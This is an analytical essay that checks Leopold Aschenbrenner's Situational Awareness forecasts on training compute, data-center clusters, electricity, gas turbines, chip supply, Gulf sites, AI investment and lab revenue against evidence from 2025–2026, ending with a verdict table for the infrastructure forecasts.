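**The training compute forecast is pending and roughly on trend.** If the forecast refers to the largest training run, compute grew at the predicted 0.5 OOMs a year until July 2025 on the best public estimates, and until mid-2026 on an unofficial one. A credible estimate of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP for any model would confirm the forecast of +2 OOMs, and will probably come well before the end of 2027. The forecast of +3 OOMs is also pending but looks unlikely to be met on time, and missing it would rule out the easiest route to five OOMs. If the laboratories still don't disclose the size of their training runs, both forecasts may end up rated "not checkable".

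**The forecast for algorithmic efficiency can't be checked with the available evidence.** Nothing contradicts Aschenbrenner's forecast of a gain of about 2 OOMs by the end of 2027, and broader measures suggest faster progress. But those measures include improvements that he excluded, and the one study that matches his definition covers only the years before his forecast period. The forecast could be checked if someone trained base models with the methods of 2023 and those of 2027, on several compute budgets, and published how much compute each set of methods needed to predict the same text equally well. The laboratories probably have such comparisons already, since they must choose their methods before they commit to an expensive run.

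## The largest clusters and the electricity to run them

Outsiders can check Aschenbrenner's hardware forecasts more closely than his forecasts about models, because AI laboratories can't hide the buildings that house their training runs, even if they keep the runs themselves secret. Epoch AI estimates the power and chips at each large site from permits, company filings and satellite images of the cooling equipment. The hardware forecasts are in the two tables of chapter IIIa of *Situational Awareness*.

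### The cluster table and its assumptions

| Year | H100-equivalents | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ~2024 | 100,000 | 100 MW | billions of dollars |
| ~2026 | 1 million | 1 GW | tens of billions |
| ~2028 | 10 million | 10 GW | hundreds of billions |
| ~2030 | 100 million | 100 GW | $1 trillion or more |

Aschenbrenner starts with the cluster that trained GPT-4, which he estimates had about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, equivalent to 10,000 H100s. He projects that the largest cluster will grow tenfold every two years.

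Aschenbrenner assumes that each H100-equivalent needs 1 kW of power and keeps that figure constant to 2030, so in his table power grows at the same rate as computing. An H100 draws 700 watts by itself, and he cites an estimate of about 1,400 watts once cooling, networking and storage are included.

For the cost column, he puts an H100 at about $25,000 and assumes chips make up half the cost of a cluster, which makes $50,000 per H100-equivalent. A cluster of 100 million would cost $5 trillion at 2024 prices. He also assumes that computing per dollar improves by 35% a year, which over six years would cut the cost to about a sixth, or a little over $800 billion. He expects builders to pay for new power plants as well.

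### The first two rows

Colossus 1, the data center that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, reached 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. Aschenbrenner's trendline passes that size in August. This was barely a forecast, though, since he published it only three months before Colossus 1 reached that size, and Meta had already bought 350,000 H100s. By March 2025 Colossus 1 had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 MW, or 1.5 kW per chip, which is close to Aschenbrenner's estimate of power per chip before he rounded it down.

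The 2026 row was a real forecast, and it did well. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) tracks xAI's next site in the same city from the first land clearing in February 2025. About 110,000 chips were running there by October 2025. By mid-June 2026 the site had an estimated 1.11 million H100-equivalents and 946 MW, at a cost of $35.8 billion. The trendline doesn't reach that size until September 2026, so the site was about three months ahead of it.

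Those 946 MW are IT power, the capacity available to the computing hardware. Aschenbrenner's figure includes cooling, for which Epoch AI usually adds 20% to 40%. By his definition, Colossus 2 is at about 1.3 GW, well above the 1 GW he predicted. Epoch AI expects its compute estimates for record-setting sites to be within a factor of 1.3 of the truth 80% of the time, so the site's true compute could be below a million H100-equivalents, but probably not by much.

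The bigger doubt is whether Colossus 2 is one cluster. Epoch AI warns that a data center might not work as one training cluster even if a network connects all its servers. SpaceXAI (xAI's new name), Anthropic and the coding company Cursor share Colossus 2, and each may have fewer than a million H100-equivalents there.

OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, is a better match because OpenAI is its only user. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* puts it at 1.02 million H100-equivalents from 1 November 2026, less than three months behind the trendline. It has about 400,000 physical chips, each worth roughly two and a half H100s. OpenAI could split the site between training and serving customers, but the forecast was about how large a cluster someone would build, and a site this large with a single user is about as good a confirmation as outsiders are likely to get.

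Aschenbrenner's cost estimate was slightly optimistic. Colossus 2 cost about $32,000 per H100-equivalent, which implies that computing per dollar has improved by about 25% a year since 2024. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, cost $48,000 per H100-equivalent, only slightly below his starting figure. If computing per dollar kept improving by 25% a year, the 2030 cluster would cost about $1.3 trillion, which is consistent with his "$1T+".

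### What could be running by 2028

The table separates operating capacity from plans. It draws on the site estimates above and two Epoch AI sources, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) and the April survey *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). Operating figures date from June to November 2026 unless marked otherwise, and all power figures are IT power.

| Site | Users | Operating | Planned | Due |
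|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1.11 million; 946 MW | 1.82 million; 1,531 MW | early 2027 |
| Stargate Abilene | OpenAI | 1.02 million; 824 MW | at full planned power | – |
| New Carlisle | Anthropic | 0.82 million; 1,037 MW | 1.7 million; 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft, OpenAI | 0.45 million (May) | 2,263 MW | mid-2028 |
| Hyperion | Meta | none (April) | 3.7 million; 1,632 MW | 2028 |
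| Stargate Shackelford County, Texas | OpenAI | none (April) | 4.2 million; about 1,400 MW | late 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico | OpenAI | none (April) | 4.6 million; 1,750 MW | late 2028 |

No site in the table comes near 10 million H100-equivalents or 10 GW. A trend extrapolation gives a much more favorable answer:

| Largest site in August 2028 | H100-equivalents | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| Today's records, growing at Aschenbrenner's 3.2 times a year | 13 million | 8.6 GW |
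| Today's records, growing at the measured rates | 15 million | 4.8 GW |
| Today's power record, doubling once a year | – | 3.7 GW |
| Largest site now planned for any time in 2028 | 4.6 million | 2.3 GW |

The measured growth rate for computing is 3.3 times a year, almost exactly Aschenbrenner's. Epoch AI fitted that rate to only ten observations, and its simulations of the measurement error gave a range of 2.3 to 5.1. The record for electrical power has grown more slowly, at 2.3 times a year, or doubling every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Computing has grown faster than power because chips now do more work per watt. The planned New Mexico site would need less than 0.4 kW of IT power per H100-equivalent, compared with 0.85 kW at Colossus 2.

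Aschenbrenner wrote that if efficiency improved unexpectedly, he would expect companies to use the same power and get more computing. Instead, the largest planned site would have about half the computing and a quarter of the power he projected for 2028. He overestimated how much electricity companies would bring to one site, and more efficient chips have made up for part of the shortfall.

In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that nothing meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 would open before the second half of 2027, and that QTS Cedar Rapids and Meta's Hyperion would then bring the size of the largest cluster back to trend. On 30 October it cut its projection for Cedar Rapids from 3.7 million H100-equivalents to 2.3 million, so the expected return to trend now depends mostly on Hyperion. If the New Mexico site opens on schedule at the end of 2028, it will be nearly a year behind Aschenbrenner's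 trendline, which reaches 4.6 million in December 2027.

A list of current construction sites can miss clusters that will be running in 2028. Colossus 2 went from cleared land to nearly a gigawatt in under 16 months, so a company could start a site next year and still have it running by then. But to match Aschenbrenner's prediction, that site would have to be more than twice the size of anything now under construction, and builders miss their dates more often than they beat them.

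Aschenbrenner's forecast that the largest cluster would cost hundreds of billions of dollars in 2028 also looks high. The New Mexico site would cost about $66 billion at Colossus 2's projected cost per megawatt, or about $120 billion at the rate implied by Stargate's advertised budget of $500 billion for a little over 9 GW. The higher estimate is close to the $100 billion cost of the cluster that Microsoft and OpenAI were rumored to be planning for 2028 when Aschenbrenner wrote.

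Aschenbrenner's 2028 prediction might still come true in another form through Stargate, the joint program of OpenAI, the cloud provider Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. Its seven US sites would total more than 9 GW of power, including cooling, and about 20 million H100-equivalents by 2029. OpenAI would then have more computing power than Aschenbrenner's 2028 cluster, though spread over five states. In April only the Abilene site was running, at 0.6 GW. It has since doubled to its planned 1.2 GW, roughly an eighth of the program's total. Plans can also change after construction starts, as they did when OpenAI dropped an expansion of Abilene to 2.1 GW and Microsoft took the adjacent site.

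To count as one cluster, such sites would have to train a model together. Aschenbrenner noted in a footnote that spreading the work over many locations would make power much easier to find. According to Epoch AI, developers have linked campuses this way, but rarely and below frontier scale. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, expects them to do so more often, because training could need 10 GW by the end of the decade and the largest US power plant has a capacity of only about 7 GW. Aschenbrenner gave the same 10 GW figure for 2028.

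His forecast for 2030 looks even less accurate. If the power record keeps doubling every ten months, the largest site would reach about 25 GW in August 2030, a quarter of the 100 GW he predicted. Ostrovsky also gives 100 GW for 2030, but as the possible demand of all AI data centers in the United States combined.

### Five percent of what?

Aschenbrenner's second table gives the power used by AI worldwide as a percentage of US electricity production: 5% in 2026, 20% in 2028 and 100% in 2030. These percentages are not AI's share of the electricity used in the United States, because, as he explains in a footnote, not all of the AI will be in the US.

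Aschenbrenner takes US electricity production as 4,250 TWh a year, so 5% is about 212 TWh. The US Energy Information Administration forecasts nearly the same total for demand in 2026, 4,248 TWh, according to Energy Connects' *Record US power demand brings AI-energy nexus into sharp focus*.

On the worldwide reading, the forecast looks good. AI-focused data centers used about 155 TWh in 2025, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures in Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). That equals 3.7% of US electricity, so their use needs to grow by 37% in 2026 to reach the predicted 5%. The IEA's central projection is that their use will triple by 2030, growing by about 25% a year, which would give 4.6% for 2026. Ostrovsky reports that data centers' power requirements have been roughly doubling every year, and at that rate the 2026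 figure would be more than 7%. The forecast falls between the two. All these figures are rough, partly because AI-focused data centers can't always be easily distinguished from ordinary ones.

The forecast fails if it is read as a statement about American use. Our World in Data estimates that AI-focused data centers probably use around 2% of US electricity, or about 85 TWh. All US data centers together, including those for email, video and banking, use close to 5%. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), from the electricity research institute EPRI, gives 4% to 5%, and Marshall (2026), in *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*, gives roughly 4.5%. These totals match Aschenbrenner's figure, but they don't confirm his forecast because they include electricity used for purposes other than AI.

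The 2028 forecast is much harder to meet. Twenty percent of US electricity production is 850 TWh, about five and a half times what AI-focused data centers used worldwide in 2025. To reach that, their use would have to grow by 76% a year for three years. The IEA's central projection for 2030 is only 465 TWh. Some critics think the IEA is too conservative about AI, and if use doubles every year, it will pass 850 TWh in 2028. I still think the forecast will probably miss, because new data centers can't run until they have a power connection.

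Forecasts for the United States alone are also well below 20% in 2028, even though they count every kind of data center:

| Forecaster | Data centers' share of US electricity |
|---|---|
| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | 11.8% in 2030 (range 9.5–15.3%) |
| EPRI | 9–17% by 2030 |
| BloombergNEF | about 12% in 2030, 20% in 2035 |

The first figure comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) and the last from a Tom's Hardware article (2026). These forecasters have been raising their forecasts, as Aschenbrenner expected they would have to. EPRI's new range for 2030 data-center demand is 60% higher than its previous scenarios. In 2024, Aschenbrenner mocked utilities for forecasting 4.7% growth in US demand over five years. The Energy Information Administration now expects 4.4% growth between 2025 and 2027 alone, though data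 centers account for only part of that.

### Power as the constraint

Aschenbrenner called power "probably the single biggest constraint" on the supply side. Much of what builders have done since makes sense only if electricity is hard to get. At least three of the seven Stargate sites use or will use their own gas plants, which Epoch AI explains as a way to avoid long waits for a grid connection. On-site plants will probably save time and raise costs. Developers of the largest campuses in Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) plan to run them entirely off the grid.

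The queue for grid connections is a serious limit. US grids have never connected more than 7.1 GW of data-center capacity in one year, according to BloombergNEF's figures. If they matched that record every year until 2035, data centers would still be 19 GW short, even with on-site gas.

Grid connections and peak capacity are scarcer than energy itself. Grids have to meet demand in the few hours of the year when it peaks, and they have spare capacity in most other hours. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the US grid could have 76 GW of spare capacity for data centers if they partly shut down during those peaks, cutting their annual use by 0.25%. Operators haven't done this because interrupting a training run is technically hard. But the estimate suggests that better scheduling could meet some of the demand that Aschenbrenner expected new power plants to meet.

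Power has clearly been a major constraint, but it is harder to say whether it has been the biggest. If it were, chips would sit in warehouses waiting for electricity, whereas a worse shortage of chips would leave companies with powered halls and nothing to put in them. At Colossus 2, chips and power seem to have arrived together. A company that plans well would try to time them that way whichever was scarcer, so this example doesn't settle the question.

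### Gas, turbines and climate pledges

Aschenbrenner proposed solving the power problem with natural gas, and he was right as far as speed is concerned. xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data center online in 122 days. For Colossus 2, it put the turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly because it expected faster approval there. A study by the research firm Cleanview, reported in E&E News' *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*, found that a third of planned US data centers would generate power on site, mostly from gas.

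IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* uses satellite tracking to show that many planned on-site gas projects are still at an early stage. One technical difficulty is that an AI data center's demand swings quickly and widely, which strains a small power plant without a grid connection.

By his own figures, Aschenbrenner underestimates how many new gas wells a 100 GW cluster would need. He says about 1,200 would be enough, each producing about 0.01 billion cubic feet a day, or 12 billion in total. But he also says that the Marcellus and Utica shale fields around Pennsylvania produce 36 billion cubic feet a day, enough for about 150 GW with ordinary generators or 250 GW with more efficient plants. At those rates, 12 billion would power only 50 to 83 GW. The cluster would need 1,400 to 2,400 wells, and his 40 rigs would take 12 to 20 months to drill them, not less than a year as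 he estimates. This makes little difference to his argument, because other parts of the project would take longer than drilling.

Getting the turbines is the slow part of building a gas plant. Aschenbrenner expected turbines to be harder to get than gas, but he thought the problem was "doable" and that companies could build combined-cycle plants, the efficient kind, in about two years. By May 2026, according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, the wait for the largest turbines had reached six years and manufacturers had sold out through 2027. A company that had reserved a turbine early might still build its plant in two years, but one that ordered in 2026 could be waiting until 2032. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* is a secondary source and gives the longest wait, not the average, but even half that wait would put a new plant well beyond two years. Aschenbrenner's claim that smaller generators would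 be faster has held up much better.

Aschenbrenner was wrong to argue that "rigid climate commitments", including those of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, were an obstacle to using gas. The companies bought gas while keeping their pledges, at least on paper. Cleanview found that gas dominates on-site projects even though many companies promised renewable energy, and Dubach reports that Meta ordered ten gas plants for Hyperion. Ostrovsky estimates that roughly 65% of data centers' power is nonrenewable in 2026, up from 60% in 2020 and higher than the 57% for the US grid as a whole.

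The build-out has not depended on gas alone. The Stargate site in Wisconsin is expected to get 70% of its power from solar, wind and batteries, and the one in Michigan will get all of its power from the local utility. Data-center operators also have conditional agreements for 45 GW from small nuclear reactors, up from 25 GW at the end of 2024, but those reactors will arrive too late to help power the 2026 or 2028 clusters.

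Aschenbrenner's other complaint, about permits and utility regulation, has held up better, since both contribute to connection queues. But he called the barriers "entirely self-made", which doesn't fit a six-year wait for a turbine. He also left out local opposition. Lordstown, Ohio, has banned future data centers, and residents have opposed the Stargate site in Michigan.

### Chips and memory

Aschenbrenner expected chips to be a smaller constraint than power. AI chips took up less than 10% of the advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them, so AI could grow for years by taking over capacity from other products. He explains in a footnote that nearly half of the demand for advanced chips came from smartphones, which sit idle most of the day, while data centers run their chips near full power around the clock. Moving production from phones to AI therefore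 raises electricity use sharply without requiring new factories.

He made an exception for advanced packaging, which connects a processor to its memory, and for the high-bandwidth memory itself. He expected these to be the main limits on chip output in the near term, but "comparatively 'easy'" to scale. SK Hynix, a South Korean maker of this memory, expects the shortage to last until 2030. The company has some reason to predict scarcity, because worried customers sign long contracts. But if its forecast is even roughly right, Aschenbrenner correctly identified the bottleneck and badly underestimated how long it would last.

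Chip supply has been large enough for the clusters he forecast. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so Colossus 2 would account for about 5% of them. A memory shortage is more likely to limit the total number of chips and raise their price than to stop the richest companies from filling one very large site.

### Have the clusters moved to the Gulf?

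Aschenbrenner wrote that "we're going to drive the AGI datacenters to the Middle East" unless America makes building easier. He feared that a Gulf government could seize the machines or help someone steal the models on them. He also passed on a rumor of a 1 GW cluster with 1.4 million H100-equivalents in Kuwait, about the size of the cluster he projected for 2026. As of June 2026, Epoch AI's list of large sites has no data center in Kuwait.

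The deals Aschenbrenner worried about went ahead with Washington's approval. In November 2025, according to Dubach, the Trump administration authorized the sale of 70,000 Nvidia GB300 chips to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company HUMAIN. At the conversion rate Epoch AI uses for Colossus 2, those chips are equivalent to about 177,000 H100s, a sixth of that site's total. HUMAIN's first deployment in Saudi Arabia was 18,000 chips.

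The biggest project is Stargate UAE, which G42 is building for OpenAI. Its backers speak of an eventual 5 GW, and Dubach reports that they planned the first 200 MW for the third quarter of 2026. In June, Epoch AI projected that the site would have the equivalent of 250,000 H100s by 1 December 2026 and 2 million by the start of 2028. Two million would make it one of the largest sites anywhere, though less than half the size planned for New Mexico. In Saudi Arabia, according to Epoch AI, the developer DataVolt has signed a $5 billion agreement for a 1.5 GW campus at Neom, with the first 300 MW due in 2028.

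The largest clusters have stayed in the United States. Every site that has had the most computing power in the world at any point since August 2024 is American, and so are the five largest that Epoch AI expects by 2028. Uptime Intelligence finds that North America accounts for 80% of the planned power capacity of giant data centers proposed in 2025. BloombergNEF expects the US to have 64% of the world's AI chips, measured by power demand, in 2033.

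America turned to gas, as Aschenbrenner had urged, so the condition in his warning was never met. It did so without the sweeping deregulation or the "new level of determination" he thought necessary, mostly because companies were willing to pay more for power they could get quickly. The Gulf states have become a second location for American AI companies, but frontier development has not moved there.

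### Verdicts

| Claim | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 cluster: 100,000 H100-equivalents, 100 MW | Vindicated, though barely a forecast | – |
| 2026 cluster: 1 million, 1 GW, tens of billions of dollars | Vindicated | Evidence that no laboratory can use a million H100-equivalents as one cluster |
| 2028 cluster: 10 million, 10 GW, hundreds of billions | Pending; unlikely at one site | A laboratory links several campuses to train one model |
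| 2030 cluster: 100 million, 100 GW, $1 trillion or more | Pending; far behind on power | Construction of a site of 20 GW or more by 2028 |
| AI worldwide uses the equivalent of 5% of US electricity in 2026 | Pending; close to target | A 2026 total well below 212 TWh |
| The same, 20% in 2028 | Pending; unlikely | Growth of more than 75% a year in 2026 and 2027 |
| Power is the biggest constraint | Not checkable as a ranking; power is clearly a major constraint | Large stocks of chips waiting for power, or powered halls waiting for chips |
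| Natural gas is the fast answer | Vindicated | Most on-site gas projects fail to open |
| Companies can build combined-cycle plants in about two years | Contradicted for new orders, on thin evidence | Turbine waits fall below a year |
| Climate pledges block gas | Contradicted | A large company cancels gas plants to keep its pledge |
| Chips are a smaller constraint than power | Not checkable yet | Memory shortages delay sites that already have power |
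| The largest clusters move to the Gulf | Pending; the record is against it | A Gulf site takes the computing record |

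## AI investment and revenue

Companies have paid for clusters of the size Aschenbrenner expected. He thought they would keep paying as long as each round of spending earned enough to justify a larger one. He forecast both global AI investment and AI revenue, and his investment forecasts have been more accurate.

### Half a trillion dollars a year

In chapter IIIa of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner estimated that the world would invest $100 billion to $200 billion in AI in 2024. He based this on Nvidia's data-center sales, which were about to reach $25 billion a quarter, or $100 billion a year, and on his estimate that chips make up only about half the cost of a data center. He assumed that investment would roughly double every year.

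| Year | His forecast for world AI investment | Capital expenditure of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about $150 billion | about $250 billion |
| 2025 | – | about $410 billion |
| 2026 | about $500 billion | $720–740 billion (company guidance) |
| 2027 | above $1 trillion | "meaningfully more" (Amazon) |
| 2028 | about $2 trillion | – |
| 2030 | about $8 trillion | – |

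Capital expenditure is money spent on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips. The 2025 figure is the Financial Times' count, and the 2026 guidance comes from *Follow the CAPEX*, a quarterly tally (Fitzgerald, 2026). The tally also shows that the four companies spent over $210 billion between July and September 2026, 84% of what they spent in all of 2024.

These totals include a lot of spending that isn't on AI. Only $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion Amazon spent that quarter went to its cloud business, AWS, which hosts ordinary websites and databases as well as AI. The totals also leave out every other buyer. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) splits Nvidia's latest quarterly data-center sales into $60.1 billion for hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest clouds, and $47.5 billion for everyone else. SpaceX,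 which now runs the Colossus data centers, planned to invest $88.1 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times.

Capital expenditure figures can also miss the cost of data centers that companies lease. Meta will fund 20% of the $41 billion cost of two data-center projects in Louisiana and Texas and rent the finished buildings, so much of that cost may never be counted as Meta's capital expenditure. Alphabet has $152 billion in leases and similar obligations that haven't started yet.

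Judging the 2026 forecast of $500 billion doesn't require a precise estimate of AI spending. Even if the four companies spent as much on things other than AI this year as they spent on everything in 2024, which is far too high an assumption, $470 billion to $490 billion would be left for AI. Spending by SpaceX and the other buyers easily covers the remaining $10 billion to $30 billion.

Aschenbrenner's own method gives a higher figure. Nvidia reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, after $89 billion the quarter before. If Nvidia's products make up 50% to 60% of the cost of a data center, as he assumed, buyers invested at an annual rate of $650 billion to $790 billion over those six months. This estimate excludes data centers filled with the chips Google and Amazon design for themselves.

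Nvidia's data-center sales have grown by about 87% a year since the spring of 2024. They now run at $430 billion a year, more than the $400 billion AMD had forecast for the entire AI accelerator market in 2027. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner called it "pretty obvious" that Nvidia would have over $200 billion in revenue in 2025, when analysts expected $120 billion to $130 billion. Its revenue in the quarter to October 2025 was $57.0 billion, an annual rate of $228 billion, which is much closer to his figure than to theirs.

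### Plans for 2027 and after

The four companies alone would spend $1 trillion in 2027 if they raised their spending 37%, about half this year's rate of increase. Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion among the four is likely unless the industry seriously slows down, as some of its leaders urged in September. Bank of America estimates up to $1.163 trillion for the hyperscalers, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). SpaceX plans another $278 billion.

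Nvidia is ordering parts on the same assumption. It has committed to buy $203 billion of supplies and manufacturing capacity in the fiscal year that starts in February 2027. If it keeps its gross margin of about 75%, those purchases could support roughly $800 billion of sales, though Nvidia still has to find the customers.

The forecasts for 2028 and 2030 are much bolder. Aschenbrenner puts $1 trillion at about 3% of US GDP, so the $8 trillion he forecasts for 2030 would be about 24%. He points out that China has invested more than 40% of its GDP for two decades, but that figure covers all investment, including homes, railways and factories, while the 24% would go to AI alone. In a footnote he says that $10 trillion a year would become plausible if AGI sped up economic growth. The $8 trillion forecast probably depends on the same condition, whereas companies reached the 2026 figure without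 it.

### The missing six months

Aschenbrenner based his revenue forecasts on a six-month doubling time, drawn from two press reports that put OpenAI's revenue run rate at $1 billion in August 2023 and $2 billion in February 2024. He expected a run rate of about $10 billion by late 2024 or early 2025, and extrapolated from there to $100 billion in mid-2026.

His trend doesn't support either date. Going from $2 billion to $10 billion takes 2.3 doublings, or 14 months, which ends in April 2025. Going from $10 billion to $100 billion takes 3.3 doublings, or 20 months, so even a start in January 2025 leads to September 2026. The whole journey from $2 billion takes

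6 × log₂(100 ÷ 2) ≈ 34 months

and ends in late December 2026. He gained about six months by rounding in his own favor twice.

| Date | Six-month doubling from $2 billion | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $25 billion | over $20 billion | – |
| End of June 2026 | $51 billion | – | over $47 billion (May); over $65 billion (end of July, one source) |
| End of September 2026 | $72 billion | about $50 billion | $71 billion |
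| End of October 2026 | $81 billion | – | $81 billion |
| End of December 2026 | $102 billion | $70 billion (its own expectation) | about $101 billion, if it adds $10 billion a month |

Anthropic's autumn figures come from its filing for a stock-market listing, as reported in The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026). OpenAI's took longer to establish. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources in late September for a figure close to $70 billion. According to *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026), later reports differed, with the Financial Times reporting that OpenAI was nearing $50 billion in September and Bloomberg reporting that it expected $70 billion by the end of the year.

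OpenAI has since told investors that its annualized revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of September, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*. That is consistent with the $10 billion it booked between July and September, an average of $40 billion a year. Since revenue was growing by nearly 50% a quarter, the annualized rate at the end of the quarter would have been about $49 billion.

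Figures from the same quarter can be used to estimate when OpenAI reached the $10 billion that Aschenbrenner forecast. OpenAI's revenue had nearly tripled in a year, so its annualized revenue a year earlier was about $14 billion. At that growth rate, it would have passed $10 billion around May 2025, a few months after the date Aschenbrenner gave and about a month after the date his trend implied.

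The growth rate that Aschenbrenner extrapolated from two data points has held up very well. OpenAI's revenue run rate rose 25-fold in the 31 months after February 2024, doubling every 6.7 months. It was about three months behind his trend in March 2026, at $25 billion, and still about three months behind in September 2026.

Anthropic's near-perfect match with the forecast in October is partly luck. Its revenue rose to the predicted level from far below, with first-half revenue 14 times as high as a year earlier. Picking whichever company is ahead at each date also makes any forecast look better. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) notes that the two companies have calculated revenue differently, so OpenAI may be less far behind than it appears in the table.

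A fast-growing company's run rate exceeds the revenue it booked over the past year. Anthropic booked $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and even with a strong final quarter it will probably end the year at around $55 billion. No laboratory can therefore reach chapter IV's figure of $100 billion in annual revenue this year.

### Does a laboratory count?

The $100 billion milestone was for a big technology company, not an AI laboratory. Those companies don't report AI revenue separately, but their cloud revenue gives a rough upper limit. Ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה* gives revenue for July to September 2026 as $30.7 billion for Google Cloud, about double the year before, and $33.2 billion for Microsoft's Azure, up 48%. Both are above $100 billion annualized but include non-AI computing.

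Google is probably closer than Meta to $100 billion in annual AI revenue. Even if AI accounted for all of Google Cloud's growth over the past year, that would be $62 billion annualized. To reach $100 billion, AI would also have had to supply more than 60% of Google Cloud's revenue a year ago, which is hard to believe. AI may also be helping Google sell search ads, but the company concedes that AI answers and its Gemini chatbot don't yet earn as much from advertising as ordinary search links do. Meta says its Muse models will be profitable "once the revenue lines are at scale", which implies that the models aren't profitable yet.

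If Anthropic reaches $100 billion in sales by the end of the year, Aschenbrenner will have been wrong about the kind of company that would reach that milestone. It mattered to him because AI would then be the main source of growth for America's largest corporations, which would go "all out" on further investment. Anthropic's sales wouldn't show that AI had become the main source of growth for Google or Microsoft.

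The laboratory's result would still be strong evidence for the rest of his argument, which was that customers would pay this much for AI before AGI arrived. He also took the trend from a laboratory. The prediction was wrong as worded, but a fair assessment includes the laboratory's result.

### The Office add-on, the bond sale and the $10 trillion company

Aschenbrenner thought it took "surprisingly little imagination" to see how AI revenue could reach $100 billion a year. Microsoft Office had about 350 million paid subscribers. If a third of them paid $100 a month for an AI add-on, it would bring in about $140 billion a year.

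Nothing close to that has happened. Microsoft's total revenue in its latest quarter was $92.3 billion, up 19%, an annualized increase of $59 billion. Azure accounts for about $43 billion of that increase, and everything else the company sells, including Office, accounts for the other $16 billion. Much of the AI revenue has come from software developers instead. Anthropic's growth depends heavily on its coding agent, Claude Code. By September, the company had 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 a year, up from just over 1,500 at the end of 2025.

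Aschenbrenner partly anticipated this in a footnote to the Office example, where he wrote that companies might be slow to fit chatbots into their work and that revenue could jump once models became drop-in remote workers. The section on reasoning models and agents covers how far firms have adopted them.

He also predicted that the $100 billion milestone would lead to a corporate bond sale of "many-hundred-billion" dollars, and perhaps to a $10 trillion company soon after. Neither is due until a company reaches the milestone. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, five of the industry's biggest borrowers, together issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026, LaC News24 reports. A single sale of the predicted size would have to exceed that total. The largest plan on record is Meta's, for $95 billion of securities. Alphabet was worth nearly $4 trillion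 before its October results, judging by the 13% fall in its shares afterwards, which wiped out about half a trillion dollars.

### Is the spending evidence of anything?

Capital expenditure reflects what executives believe about AI, and they can be wrong. Aschenbrenner cites Britain's railway boom of the 1840s and the telecom boom of the late 1990s to show that investment on this scale is possible. Both booms ended in crashes. The railways and cables stayed useful, but many investors lost their money.

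The companies now spend about as much on property and equipment as they take in from operations. In the first nine months of 2026, the four largest spent $496.7 billion and took in $498 billion, according to the Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). A year earlier they had $144 billion left over. Alphabet and Meta have stopped buying back their own shares, and in the latest quarter only Microsoft had cash left after its investments.

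Alphabet spends about 65% of its infrastructure budget on servers and networking gear, which it expects to last six years. If the other three companies have a similar mix, the hardware all four buy in 2026 will cost them about $79 billion a year in depreciation until the early 2030s. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue run rate of roughly $130 billion this autumn, but that revenue also has to cover many other expenses.

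Some of the money invested in AI companies also returns to the investors as payment for computing power. Amazon and Google each hold a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*, and both sell it computing power. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, counts at least $269 billion that Anthropic has agreed to pay Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also resell its models. Nvidia, Google, Microsoft, Broadcom and other partners agreed to buy another $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in November.

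If a supplier invests in a customer and the customer spends the money on the supplier's chips, both can report growth without any outside buyer. These ties also let financial trouble spread from one company to another. Anthropic warns in its filing that some of its suppliers depend on borrowed money, and that it may not get its computing capacity if lenders pull back.

Aschenbrenner called the boom "investment-led" and said that investment would outpace revenue, because companies order chips years before they can sell what the chips produce. So the gap between investment and revenue doesn't by itself contradict him. The circular deals also can't explain most of Anthropic's sales, because the $26 billion is about four months of revenue at October's rate, and Anthropic had booked its $33.2 billion before those investors paid for their new shares.

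Anthropic's revenue also nearly covers its operating costs. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports an operating margin of minus 3% for the latest quarter and attributes $94.3 billion of the year's $104 billion net loss to a non-cash accounting charge.

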